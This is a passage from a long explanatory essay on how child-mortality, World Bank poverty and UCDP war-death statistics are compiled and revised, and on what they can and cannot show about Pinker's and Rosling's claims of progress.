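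Even the people who compile these series can easily misread them. Sharrow and colleagues conclude that the slowdown was more pronounced among newborns, but in their own figures the pace of decline dropped by 54% for newborns and by 63% for children between one month and five years old.

UN IGME's estimates stop at 2024, before the United States, Britain, Germany and other donors began cutting their aid budgets. For 2025 and 2026 there are only projections and partial figures. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that deaths under five would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. That is lower than the UN's 4.9 million for 2024, so the foundation must have started from a lower 2024 estimate. Estimates can differ because more than one group models child deaths. *A Survival Framework for Estimating Child Mortality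 Rates using Multiple Data Types* (2026) names two such groups, UN IGME and the Global Burden of Disease study.

Parrou and Kraus report that more recent projections, which account for the aid cuts, show child mortality barely falling. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that 29.7 million children would die between 2025 and 2030 if death rates stayed at their 2024 level, 2.4 million more than if the current decline continued.

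Predictions of the damage from the aid cuts vary widely. ONE's *The Hope Report 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 22 million additional deaths by 2030, including 5.4 million children. In a Reuters interview published by Khaleej Times as *Wiping out measles impossible due to vaccine hesitancy in rich countries* (2026), Bill Gates said that the cuts had probably caused many deaths. He did not expect the direst predictions, of more than 10 million, to come true, and one reason he gave was that some of the money had returned. Nobody has counted these deaths, and Center for Global Development's *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* argues that the effect of humanitarian aid cuts is unknown because there are no representative data from the places concerned.

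Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports a WHO estimate that measles killed 72,000 people in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000 and the lowest number on record. But 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks that year. Measles also accounts for such a small part of child mortality that total deaths could easily have risen while measles deaths fell.

### The argument for trusting counts

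A year after publishing *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker answered his critics in Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars*. He used Rosling's word "factfulness" for the habit of fitting one's understanding of the world to the evidence. The argument that the two men share can be set out like this:

1. Nearly everyone values health, long life, prosperity, knowledge and safety, so an increase in them over time is progress.
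2. Counts treat every life as equal, including the lives of people whom the news ignores.
3. Intuition is biased, because it draws on news of rare and terrible events.
4. Therefore, when counts and intuition disagree about whether the world has improved, the counts should prevail.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the counts could be even worse than intuition. The argument also needs the premise that the counts have smaller errors than intuition does. Pinker offers some support for this premise. He says he chose the most objective measures he could find, and remarks that dead bodies are "hard to fudge". He also maintains that changing a definition can move a trend line up or down but can't turn a steep rise into a steep fall.

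Mortality is probably the best indicator for this argument. Parents in Oslo and N'Djamena alike want their children to live, and a death is the same event in both cities. Comparing incomes in the two cities would require converting prices and deciding what counts as poor. Some deaths around birth are open to dispute, since one doctor may record a stillbirth where another records a live birth and a death. But that can't explain why deaths after the first month have fallen faster than deaths among newborns. Since 2000 the child mortality rate has fallen by 39 per 1,000, which is about nine times the width of the uncertainty range around the current estimate.

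The premise that counts treat every life as equal holds less well. Pinker sees equal counting as a moral advantage because it prevents people from favouring victims who are photogenic or close to home. A random survey does give a village that no reporter has visited its proper chance of inclusion. But the data are oldest in countries with conflict or weak governments, where the latest good figures are 8.7 years old on average. Many children who die there have equal weight in principle but enter the world total only as part of an extrapolation, so statisticians know much less about them.

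The premise that intuition is biased may be weakest for child mortality. Nearly everyone in Alkhanishvili's Georgian survey got this trend right, and Rosling's students misjudged levels, not a trend. Where people already know the direction of change, figures are still useful for measuring its size and speed.

### What a falling death rate leaves open

Even accurate mortality figures can't show why deaths fell. Rwanda trained 58,000 community health workers, four for every village, and Parrou and Kraus report that its under-five mortality rate has dropped from 184 to 38 per 1,000 since 2000. They present the workers as an example of countries driving change from within. But child mortality fell throughout the region, and if Rwanda's rate had fallen only as fast as sub-Saharan Africa's, it would now be about 86. The health workers may explain much of the difference between 86 and 38, but so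 may the country's recovery from the 1994 genocide, which had left it with an unusually high rate in 2000.

Identifying the cause of a worsening figure is just as hard. UNICEF's *Hundreds of Health and Nutrition Facilities Closed As Somalia's Child Crisis Deepens* reports that admissions of Somali children with severe malnutrition and complications rose by 32% in the first half of 2026. The agency's spokesman, James Elder, attributed the rise to aid cuts, not to more children becoming sick. He said the cuts had closed 205 health and nutrition facilities, so children were reaching hospital later and in worse condition. That may well be the main reason, but Elder also described a drought that had killed families' cattle, which could make more children malnourished. The rise in admissions is consistent with both explanations.

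Lower mortality also doesn't show that life as a whole has improved. Pinker doesn't claim that it does, since he also uses data on income, education, violence, oppression and happiness, and he replies separately to critics who say such lists omit the most important things. Death statistics can be ambiguous even about distress. WHO reports that self-harm is the leading cause of death among girls aged 15 to 19. This could mean that more girls are in despair, but a cause can also become the leading one because deaths from infections have fallen.

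A world average can also hide places where child mortality has risen. The Insider reports that between 2000 and 2024 under-five mortality rose from 21.5 to 24.2 per 1,000 in Venezuela, and from 30.3 to 37.9 in the Palestinian territories. A Venezuelan who says that young children's chances of survival have got worse is right about her own country, and would be wrong only if she assumed the same of the rest of the world.

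Accurate figures about past progress do not settle whether it will continue. Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, accepts Pinker's facts but not his optimism. He imagines a book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Every figure in it could have been correct, and its author could have sensibly argued that an absurd number of things would have to go wrong at once to undo that progress. Pinker agrees that progress is not guaranteed and says the future depends on what people do now. His reasons for hope therefore depend on whether the causes of the improvement are still operating.

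The slowdown since 2015 shows how a forecast from a trend can fail without any catastrophe. If the decline of the previous fifteen years had continued, there would have been about 30 child deaths per 1,000 births in 2024, but the actual rate was 37.4, a difference of roughly 900,000 deaths that year. Very few people could have noticed the slowdown from experience or the news, because child mortality was still falling. A reader who had learned from Pinker's charts that things were getting better would have been right, but far too hopeful about the pace, and only newer figures could have corrected the mistake.

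In the poorest countries, that correction may take years. If child deaths began to rise there in 2025, many governments would have no good data on the increase until the early 2030s. The wait could become even longer, since WHO warns that the surveys also need sustained funding, and donors who cut aid may also be cutting funds for the surveys that would measure the effects.

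## Poverty statistics and the choice of what counts as poor

Statisticians have to decide who counts as poor before they can count them, a problem that arises much less with deaths. The most widely used threshold for extreme poverty is the World Bank's *international poverty line*, which since June 2025 has been $3.00 a person a day in 2021 prices. By that standard, the number of extremely poor people fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's overview page *Poverty*.

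When the Bank replaced its old line of $2.15 with this one, its estimate of the number of extremely poor people rose by 125 million, even though data it published at the same time showed that the poorest people had more to live on than it had thought. This happened because of how the Bank arrives at its number.

### How the World Bank counts the poor

The World Bank starts with household surveys. In most poor countries interviewers ask what a household consumed, while in rich countries they usually ask about income after tax. The wording of the questions affects the results a good deal. India's older surveys asked about consumption over the previous 30 days. Households report consuming more in the newer surveys, which ask about the last seven days for perishable food and the last year for a few rarely bought items.

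The Bank then converts the answers into a common currency at *purchasing power parity* (PPP), the amount of local money that buys what one dollar buys in the United States. Suppose a basket of goods costs $10 in the United States and 200 rupees in India. The rate is then 20 rupees to the dollar, and someone living on 50 rupees a day has $2.50. If new price data show that the basket really costs 220 rupees, the same person has $2.27, although nothing in her life has changed.

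The surveys come from different years, so the World Bank adjusts their results to a common year. If a country has surveys on both sides of that year, the Bank combines them and gives the nearer one more weight. If the latest survey predates that year, the Bank applies the growth recorded in the national accounts, the statistics that include GDP, and assumes that everyone's consumption grew at the same rate. For example, suppose a family had $2.80 a person in 2019 and the economy then grew by 10% per head. The family would appear in the 2024 figures with $3.08, just above the poverty line. If it had really gained only 4%, it would have $2.91 and still be poor. The Center for Global Development warned some years ago that consumption had been growing much faster in the national accounts than in surveys, so this step would tend to exaggerate the fall in poverty.

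To set the international poverty line, the World Bank collects the poverty lines that governments use at home. These are hard to compare directly, so the Bank finds the daily amount that gives each country's official poverty rate in its own data. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) gives the example of Ethiopia, where the official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians lived on $2.59 a day or less, so the Bank treats Ethiopia's line as $2.59. It then takes the median line for low-income countries. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) reports 23 such lines, with Burkina Faso's in the middle at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

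The extreme poverty rate is the share of the world's people whose consumption or income falls below the international poverty line. A single threshold makes countries comparable in principle, but this one is the median of 23 national lines that range from about $1.50 to $5. Many cluster near $2.00 or $3.40, and the median falls in the gap between, so it could move a long way if a few governments revised their lines or their countries left the low-income group. However, other ways of averaging the current lines give similar values.

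### Why the count rose in June 2025

Prices in the United States rose by about 11% between 2017 and 2021, so the old line of $2.15 in 2017 prices is equivalent to about $2.38 in 2021 prices. Our World in Data calculates that with a line of $2.38 the new data would put about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024. The Bank's earlier estimate for that year was 692 million, and its new one was 817 million. The change therefore has two parts:

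817 − 692 = (540 − 692) + (817 − 540) = −152 + 277 = 125 million

A person at the top of the world's poorest tenth had 16% more purchasing power in the new data than in the old, partly because of the new Indian survey and partly because the new prices made poor countries look cheaper to live in. This lowered the count of poor people, but the higher poverty line added 277 million, which more than cancelled the reduction.

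The World Bank attributes most of the rise in its poverty line to better surveys, chiefly in West Africa. These surveys recorded consumption that earlier ones had missed, particularly of things other than food. Governments raised their own lines to match, not because they had become more ambitious about what it means to escape poverty. Mali's line went from $1.95 to $3.41 and Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51, with the earlier figures in 2017 prices and the later ones in 2021 prices.

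Suppose an old survey catches only three-quarters of what people consume. A man who lives on $2.80 a day appears to live on $2.10, so he counts as poor under a poverty line of $2.15. When a better survey records the full $2.80, he no longer counts as poor, though he is no better off. In *How Improved Household Surveys Influence National and International Poverty Rates*, Mahler, Foster and Tetteh-Baah (2024) report that when surveys improve, national poverty rates barely change on average, because governments adjust their lines, but rates at the fixed international line fall, sometimes dramatically.

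Raising the international line corrects that error but introduces another, because the new line also applies to countries that still use old surveys. A woman there who lives on $3.60 a day would appear to live on $2.70 and now count as extremely poor. So the 540 million probably leaves out some people the old standard would have included, and the 817 million probably includes some whom a better survey would place above the line. In *The Impact of Questionnaire Design on Global Poverty*, Mahler, Lakner and colleagues, who include several of the Bank's own poverty economists, call the measures behind the rates "fundamentally not comparable".

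The revision also changed where the poor seem to live. For 2022, the World Bank (2025) raised the rate in sub-Saharan Africa from 37.0% to 45.5% and cut the rate in South Asia from 9.7% to 7.3%. India accounts for most of the South Asian drop. Michail Moatsos of Maastricht University, in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025), cites an estimate that the new Indian survey alone removed 125 million people from the count for 2021. Without that survey, the June revision would have added roughly 250 million people instead of 125 million.

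Moatsos also lists three World Bank estimates of extreme poverty in India in 2011: 22.8% using 2011 price data, 16.2% using 2017 data and 27.1% using 2021 data. He attributes the differences to the price data, though the Bank's switch to a different measure of Indian consumption probably explains some of them. In the June factsheet that announces its new poverty line, the Bank reports that extreme poverty in India fell from 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23. Those figures appear to use the old line of $2.15, since 16.2% matches the estimate in 2017 prices.

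Earlier revisions had moved the figures in both directions. New prices for 2005 added about 400 million people to the count of the poor. New prices for 2011 would have cut the count by almost half if the poverty line had stayed the same, according to Devex's *Global absolute poverty fell by almost half on Tuesday*. Development Initiatives notes that the 2022 change to a $2.15 line moved the world rate only from 9.3% to 9.1%.

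### Where the figures stand in 2026

The Bank publishes a new edition of its data every few months and revises past years each time. The year 2024 has already had five values:

| Edition of the data | Extremely poor people in 2024 | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (line of $2.15) | 692 million | about 8.5% |
| June 2025 (line of $3.00) | 817 million | 10.0% |
| September 2025 | about 839 million | 10.3% |
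| March 2026 | 847 million | 10.4% |
| September 2026 | 824 million | 10.1% |

The last three rows differ because of new surveys and other updates to the data. The largest contribution to the increase in March came from a new survey in Pakistan, which added 21 million people to the total for its region (World Bank, 2026). The World Bank (2026) then lowered the total in September, mainly because a recent survey replaced an extrapolation in South Asia. As with the UN's estimates of child deaths, comparing figures from different editions can suggest a rise that never took place.

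The figure of 811 million for 2026 is a *nowcast*, an estimate the Bank makes from economic projections before the surveys exist. It fits the September 2026 edition, which puts the 2026 rate at 9.8%. Radio Generation's *UN sounds alarm as 826 million people remain in extreme poverty worldwide* gives a higher number for the same year from a United Nations report, which probably used an earlier edition.

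The main conclusion of the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) is that progress against poverty has stopped. It finds the same poverty rate in 2026 as in 2019, and calculates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if poverty had kept falling at its 2000–2013 pace. The comparison with 2019 is less firm than it sounds, because surveys from around that year covered less than half of the people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so the Bank had to project the 2019 rate too. But the slowdown was also visible in the data before the new poverty line was introduced.

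The Bank expects both the poverty rate and the number of poor people to be higher in 2030 than today if economies keep growing at their 2010–2019 pace. A year earlier, it had projected a 2030 rate of 9%, or about 770 million people, which is fewer than now. The projections evidently depend on the growth assumed.

One reason to expect slow progress against extreme poverty is that populations are growing faster where it is common. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, reports growth of nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, and 0.5% elsewhere. The world poverty rate can therefore rise even while the rate in every country falls. Similarly, the growing share of births in sub-Saharan Africa has slowed the fall in world child mortality. More than half of the extremely poor also now live in countries where poverty has increased over the past ten years.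 If countries stay on their current paths, Mahler expects a world extreme poverty rate of about 15% by 2050.

### The dispute over the long trend

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart from Our World in Data in which the share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from 94% in 1820 to 10%. Jason Hickel, an anthropologist then at the University of London, attacked it in the Guardian. The biologist Jerry Coyne asked Pinker for a response and published it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, with long extracts from Hickel's article.

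Hickel's most radical objection concerns the early part of the chart. He points out that researchers have collected proper poverty data only since about 1981. Before colonisation and the enclosure of common land, he argues, most people could live with little money because they had land, water, forests, livestock and customs of sharing. Colonisers and landlords took these away and left people to work for wages that did not make up for the loss. On this view, a chart based on money income wrongly shows dispossession as progress.

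Leaving the commons out of a family's income can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose a family grows food worth $1.50 a person and takes firewood, grazing and fish worth another $1.00 from the commons. It then loses both the land and the commons, and works for wages worth $2.00 a person. A statistician who left out the commons would record a rise from $1.50 to $2.00, although the family's income had fallen from $2.50 to $2.00.

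Pinker called Hickel's picture of the past a "romantic fairy tale" and cited historians who had studied contemporary accounts, wills and government records. *How do we know the history of extreme poverty?* (2019), by Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data, gave a more specific answer. Historical estimates do include the value of food that people grew for themselves, because researchers try to reconstruct everything a society produced, not only what it sold. This refutes the claim that the chart counts only money, but it only partly answers the point about commons, because nobody has good records of what people took from forests and pastures in 1820, let alone of how secure they felt in using them.

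If more than two in five newborns died before the age of five in 1800, most families can't have lived well in every sense, though infections killed many children who had enough to eat. But high mortality doesn't establish that 94% of people were extremely poor, or that life improved steadily afterward. Even the Bank's own series, which shows the extreme poverty rate falling from about 60% in 1950 to 10% today, relies on a model for the years before 1981. Mahler says that the estimates for the early decades require strong assumptions about how economic growth reached the poor and carry significant uncertainty. Estimates for 1820 must be far more uncertain.

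None of this much weakens the evidence that extreme poverty has declined since 1990. Surveys cover most of that period, and modern consumption surveys include the value of food that families grow and eat themselves. People have continued to lose land and forests, but those losses would cancel the measured gains only if they were very large and affected a large share of the people who left extreme poverty.

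### Numbers, shares and the height of the line

Hickel also argued that the line, then $1.90, was far too low and that about $7.40 would be more reasonable. He wrote that the number of people below that higher line had risen since 1981. Pinker replied that the level of the line doesn't matter, because the whole distribution of incomes has shifted upwards and the trend is the same at every line.

Pinker is right about shares and wrong about numbers. If *N* is the world's population and *F* is the share below some line, the number of poor people is *N* × *F*. From 1990 to 2026, *N* grew from about 5.3 billion to 8.3 billion. The number of people below a line therefore falls only if the share falls by more than

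1 − 5.3/8.3 = 36%

The next table compares three poverty lines in 2021 prices. Hickel's line of $7.40 in 2011 prices would be nearly $9 in 2021 prices, so the middle row is close to his standard. That row's 1990 figure comes from the June 2025 edition, and its 2026 figure comes from the Bank's 2026 report.

| Line, a person a day | 1990 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 2.3 billion (43%) | 811 million in 2026 (10%) |
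| $8.30, typical of upper-middle-income countries | 3.7 billion (70%) | 3.7 billion in 2026 (45%) |
| $30, typical of rich countries | no figure | 6.5 billion in 2024 (80%) |

The share of people below the $8.30 line has fallen by about 36% since 1990, just enough to offset population growth, so the number below it is the same as it was then. The number below the $30 line must have risen, because more people now live below it than were alive in 1990. Coyne suggests that a rising number below a high line may reflect growing inequality, but population growth alone can also produce that rise.

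Whether the share or the number of people in poverty deserves more weight depends on the question. The share is the right measure of a newborn's chance of growing up poor, while the number is needed to judge how much hardship exists. But the number can rise because of progress. When a poor country saves children who would once have died, many of them grow up poor, which adds to the count. If everyone's chances of avoiding poverty improve, the share can't rise merely because the population has grown.

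Hickel added that most of the gains had taken place in China. The World Bank's figures largely support him on the number of people who left extreme poverty. Its *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon* puts about a billion extremely poor people in China in 1990 and almost none by 2015, a drop equal to roughly two-thirds of the worldwide decline. The Bank describes progress without China and India as much more modest. Pinker answered with a list of other successes, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Vietnam. A rough calculation of the poverty rate supports him. Outside China, extreme poverty fell from 31% of people in 1990 (about 1.3 billion of 4.2 billion) to about 12% today.

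### Lines based on what people need

Another complaint is that the Bank's line doesn't correspond to any particular standard of living. It is based on poverty lines set by governments with different views about nutrition, housing and household size, and the Bank converts it using prices that reflect average consumption, not what the poor buy. In 2016 a commission on global poverty that the Bank had set up under the economist Tony Atkinson recommended leaving the line alone until 2030 and adding a second measure based on the cost of basic needs. The Bank has since changed the line twice. It declined to adopt the second measure, saying it should not tell countries how to define poverty.

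Robert Allen, an economic historian, set out such a measure in *Absolute Poverty* (2017). For each country he looked for the cheapest diet that would supply enough calories, protein and other nutrients at local prices. In symbols, one chooses quantities *q* of each food to minimise

*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*q*ₙ

while meeting every nutritional requirement, where each *p* is a local price. Allen then added the cost of housing, clothing and fuel, with more fuel for cold climates. The resulting line differs in dollars from country to country but is meant to buy the same standard of living everywhere.

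A poverty line based on the cost of basic needs can also show a different trend from the World Bank's. Suppose a man has $3.10 a day in a country where basic needs cost $2.50. If a rise in the price of rice pushes that cost to $3.30 while clothes and telephones become cheaper, a general price index might not change. The World Bank would still count him as just above extreme poverty, but he could no longer afford enough food, fuel and shelter.

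Moatsos used European data to show how much a single poverty line can distort poverty counts. A project for the European Commission had calculated comparable basic-needs lines for every EU country. He replaced them with their median, $21.82 a day, following the World Bank's method. The number of people counted as poor fell by 82% in Finland and rose by 56% in Romania. Countries' poverty rates changed by almost seven percentage points on average, when the average rate was only 15%. The people and their incomes stayed the same, so these differences came only from changing the line. The size of the error could be quite different in poor countries.

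The historical results do not all support one side. Allen found much more poverty than the Bank did at the time, especially in Asia. In a 2021 chapter for the OECD, Moatsos applied a basic-needs measure as far back as 1820. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's people were extremely poor then and about a tenth in 2018. His 1820 figure is well below the 94% on Gates's chart, but he still finds a very large fall.

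Sullivan and Hickel, in *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), compared labourers' wages with the price of basic goods from the sixteenth century onward, alongside evidence on height and mortality. They argue that extreme poverty was not the normal condition of humanity before capitalism, and that welfare declined in many regions as they came under European economic control and recovered only much later. Wages are an uncertain guide for periods when most people worked their own or a lord's land, and the result depends on how many days a year labourers found work. Their argument is partly compatible with Moatsos's estimates, because a series that begins in 1820 can't show whether conditions were better in 1600.

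The estimates conflict most sharply for China. Sullivan, Moatsos and Hickel estimated in 2023 that an average of less than 6% of Chinese people could not afford basic needs between 1981 and 1990, and that this share rose to a peak of 68% in the 1990s as market reforms raised food and housing prices. The World Bank's figures imply that nearly nine in ten Chinese people were extremely poor in 1990. China's life expectancy in the 1980s was high for such a poor country, which fits the lower estimate better. But the state rationed many goods, so low official prices are weak evidence that people could buy as much as they needed. Whichever estimate is closer to the truth, the gap is too wide to claim that the trend is the same under every definition.

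### Which conclusions survive a change of line

The share of people in poverty has fallen greatly since 1990 at both the $3.00 and $8.30 lines. The Bank's 2025 revision raised the estimated extreme poverty rate from about 37% to 43% for 1990 and from 9.0% to 10.5% for 2022, so the rate fell by roughly three-quarters with or without the revision. The slowdown since about 2015 also appears with both the old and new lines. Moatsos's basic-needs estimates put the share in poverty today far below its 1820 level.

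Other conclusions are much less secure. Whether the number of poor people has fallen depends on where the poverty line is set. The trend within a single country may depend on which prices the researcher uses, as in China. The number of poor people in any given year is uncertain by at least a hundred million, and the balance between Africa and South Asia changes with the surveys. Whether poverty rose or fell in particular regions before 1950 is still unsettled. The Bank's series also can't be used to determine whether markets caused the decline, though both Hickel and Pinker wrote as if the figures were relevant to that question.

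A headcount does not measure how far below the poverty line people are. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* reports that average consumption worldwide rose from $13 to $22 a day between 1990 and 2026, while average consumption among the extremely poor rose only from $1.80 to $1.95. The figures for the extremely poor are easy to misread because they do not follow the same people over time. Suppose that three people live on $1.00, $2.00 and $2.90 a day, an average of $1.97. If each of them gains 10%, the third crosses the poverty line and is no longer counted, so average consumption among the poor falls to $1.65 even though all three people are better off.

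Multiplying the number of poor people by their average distance from the line is more informative. In 1990, 2.3 billion people were on average $1.20 a day short, a total of about $2.8 billion a day. In 2026, 811 million people are on average $1.05 short, or about $0.85 billion a day. The total shortfall has dropped by about 70%, and its share of the world's consumption has fallen from about 4% to less than 0.5%. Ending the remaining poverty would therefore cost everyone else far less than it would have in 1990.

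## Violence statistics and the problem of rare catastrophes

Child mortality and poverty usually change by only a few percent a year. Deaths from war and massacre can double within a year, and a single world war can kill more people than a century of smaller conflicts. So even people who agree on the death counts can disagree about how much a quiet period shows, because the worst war may not have happened yet.

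### How researchers in Uppsala count the dead

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, UCDP for short, produces some of the most widely used figures on deaths from organised violence. Each year it searches the world's news for reports of people killed or injured and finds about 50,000. Its staff read these, along with material from aid groups, UN bodies and local monitors, and record some 10,000 to 12,000 violent events. Each event goes into one of three categories:

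- *state-based conflict*, in which a government fights another government or an organised armed group over territory or control of the government
- *non-state conflict*, in which organised groups, such as drug cartels, fight each other
- *one-sided violence*, in which a government or an organised group attacks unarmed civilians

UCDP counts deaths only if the fighting between two opponents, or one group's attacks on civilians, killed at least 25 people in at least one calendar year. If a government fights three separate rebel groups and 20 people die in each conflict every year, UCDP would record none of the 60 annual deaths. Such omissions hardly affect the world total, which depends mostly on a few large wars, but they can hide much of the violence in a single country. A state-based conflict counts as a *war* in any year when it causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths.

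The *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines battle-related deaths as those that result directly from combat. The count includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombing, but excludes people who die of hunger or disease because of a war and people killed in attacks aimed only at civilians. UCDP gives a best, a low and a high estimate for each conflict. If one report gives 40 deaths and another gives 100, and the staff can't tell which is more reliable, the best estimate is 40. The best estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than to a midpoint, and Pettersson considers it very unlikely that fewer people died.

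As with infant deaths, better coverage can make violence appear to rise. Reporters and mobile phones may reach more war zones now than in 1990, which could account for part of any recorded increase since then.

### The figures for 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) gives 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight of them were between states, also a record, and 13 were wars. About 244,600 people died in organised violence:

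| Category | Deaths in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict | about 153,000 | 63% |
| One-sided violence against civilians | 76,500 | 31% |
| Non-state conflict | 14,500 | 6% |

The university doesn't state the number in the top row, but subtraction gives it. The 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine were about 62% of all battle-related deaths, which also implies a total of about 153,000.

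Reports often call the whole 245,000 "battle deaths". The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which publishes a yearly analysis of the Uppsala data, used "battle-related violence" for all of them. DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) described the 76,500 victims of attacks on civilians as part of the battle-related deaths. UCDP's definition excludes these victims, so including them overstates deaths in battle by roughly half.

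It also obscures what changed. PRIO puts the 2024 total at 188,000, so deaths rose by about 57,000 in 2025. Deaths in attacks on civilians rose by about 62,000, mainly because of massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary alliance captured the city of El Fasher. If both totals cover the same categories, deaths in all other fighting fell slightly.

The summary of Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, on PRIO's publication page gives a different total, "more than 255,000 fatalities". Its figures for one-sided and non-state violence are the same, so the extra 10,000 deaths would have to come from state-based conflict, and Ukraine's share of battle-related deaths would then be about 58%, not 62%. The lower total matches both Uppsala's announcement and PRIO's press release, so 255,000 is probably a mistake or a figure from another version of the data.

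Later revisions can be larger than that. Davies, Pettersson and Sollenberg originally counted almost 160,000 deaths in 2024, about 28,000 fewer than PRIO now gives. If UCDP later adds as many deaths to 2025, battle deaths will have risen that year after all. Rankings of years are also unstable. DW reports that only 1994 and 2021 were deadlier than 2025, but Davies, Engström and colleagues put deaths in 2022 at 310,000 in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*. The new ranking can be right only if UCDP has since lowered that figure by at least 65,000, perhaps by moving deaths in Ethiopia's civil war to 2021.

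Violence statistics can leave out a genocide, depending on which categories of death they count. Our World in Data's *Counting world conflict deaths* points out that series covering only state-based conflict show no jump in 1994, when killers in Rwanda massacred some 800,000 people, because those deaths are classed as one-sided violence.

### Pinker's claim and deaths per head

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined over the course of history. The book covers tribal raiding, murder, slavery, torture, lynching and the beating of children as well as war. Michael Spagat, who studies war statistics, said in a talk that much of the book would hold even if its claims about war were wrong. Murders are numerous and no single one kills millions, so chance is a poor explanation for a murder rate that stays low for decades. The dispute is mostly about what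 Pinker, following the historian John Gaddis, calls the *long peace*, the absence since 1945 of wars between great powers and the near-absence of wars between developed countries.

Pinker usually measures violence by deaths per head. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he argues that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same, something must have improved. He adds that anyone who cared only about absolute numbers would have to prefer halving the population, with no change in the rates of rape and murder, to cutting those rates by a third.

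Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects to dividing war deaths by the world's population because a war in Yemen would then count as less violent if Canada's population doubled. World population has grown so fast that this division nearly always produces an apparent decline. A war that kills a million people in a world of one billion kills 100 in every 100,000. The same death toll in today's world of 8.3 billion would be 12 in every 100,000. An average person's risk would be almost nine-tenths lower, though people had not become more peaceful.

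As with poverty, the share of the population affected is the right measure of one person's risk, which was about 3 in 100,000 for organised violence in 2025. Raw counts are better for finding out whether wars have become rarer or smaller, unless there is evidence that wars grow in proportion to the world's population.

Another problem with comparisons to the distant past is that many of the old death tolls are little more than guesses. Pinker says that at least nine atrocities before the twentieth century may have been worse than the Second World War in proportion to population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports that historians attribute 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. That would be over 5% of the people then alive, compared with about 3% for the Second World War. But the estimate relied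 on tax censuses, and the drop in the recorded population may partly reflect a loss of tax collectors. If the true toll was a tenth as large, the rebellion killed about 0.5% of humanity.

### Why heavy tails make a quiet period hard to interpret

War deaths have a *heavy tail*, which means that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Lewis Fry Richardson studied this pattern in the mid-twentieth century. Pinker, summarizing Richardson's work, reports that about 2% of wars caused 80% of the deaths.

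The usual model is a *power law*. The probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to

*x*^(−α), for all *x* above some minimum

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. It follows that the share of wars above the minimum that kill at least *x* people is

(*x* / minimum)^(−(α − 1))

Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With each tenfold increase in deaths, wars at least that deadly become about 3.4 (10^0.53) times as rare. This ratio is the same at every size, so a war that has killed a million people is as likely to reach ten million as one that has killed 10,000 is to reach 100,000. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data, was about 2,400 times the minimum size, and the formula implies that roughly one war in 60 would be at least that large.

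Clauset points out that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random could meet thousands of tiny ones and badly underestimate the average. Similarly, the average size of past wars is a poor guide to the average of all the wars that could happen. Heavy-tailed errors can cause similar trouble when an AI system searches through many plans for the one with the best projected figures.

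Long gaps between the largest wars are also to be expected. Suppose that wars on the scale of a world war come at random, at an average rate of two a century, or 0.02 a year. The probability of none in 80 years is

e^(−0.02 × 80) = e^(−1.6) = 0.20

There would be a 20% chance of a peace as long as the one since 1945 even if the danger had not changed. It would take 150 years without such a war to bring the chance below 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

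Eighty years without a world war are still some evidence that the danger has fallen. If world wars had become impossible, the chance of seeing none would be 100%, five times the 20% chance at the old rate. Someone who began with even odds that the danger had vanished could therefore reasonably move to five to one, or 83%, and someone who began at 10% could move to about 36%. The absence of world wars alone can't support a stronger conclusion, because no hypothesis can give that absence a probability above 100%.

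### Tests for a decline in war

Cirillo and Taleb compiled 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. Their method, *extreme value theory*, uses the largest events in a record to estimate the chance of still larger ones. The tail was so heavy that the fitted formula gave wars an infinite average size. That is impossible, because no war can kill more people than exist, so they replaced each death toll *y* with

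φ(*y*) = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *y*) / (*H* − *L*))

where *L* is the smallest toll they considered and *H* is the world's population. This hardly changes most tolls but stretches those near *H* towards infinity, so the standard methods apply. They then converted the results back. After scaling past tolls to today's population, they estimated that conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths have a true average of 37 million, about twice the average in the historical record. The record understates the average because it contains too few of the rarest and largest events.

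Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least five million deaths had come 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one proved little. Over the past five centuries, the timing of large conflicts fitted a *Poisson process*, in which events come at random at a constant average rate. They concluded that the data were not evidence for or against a change in violence.

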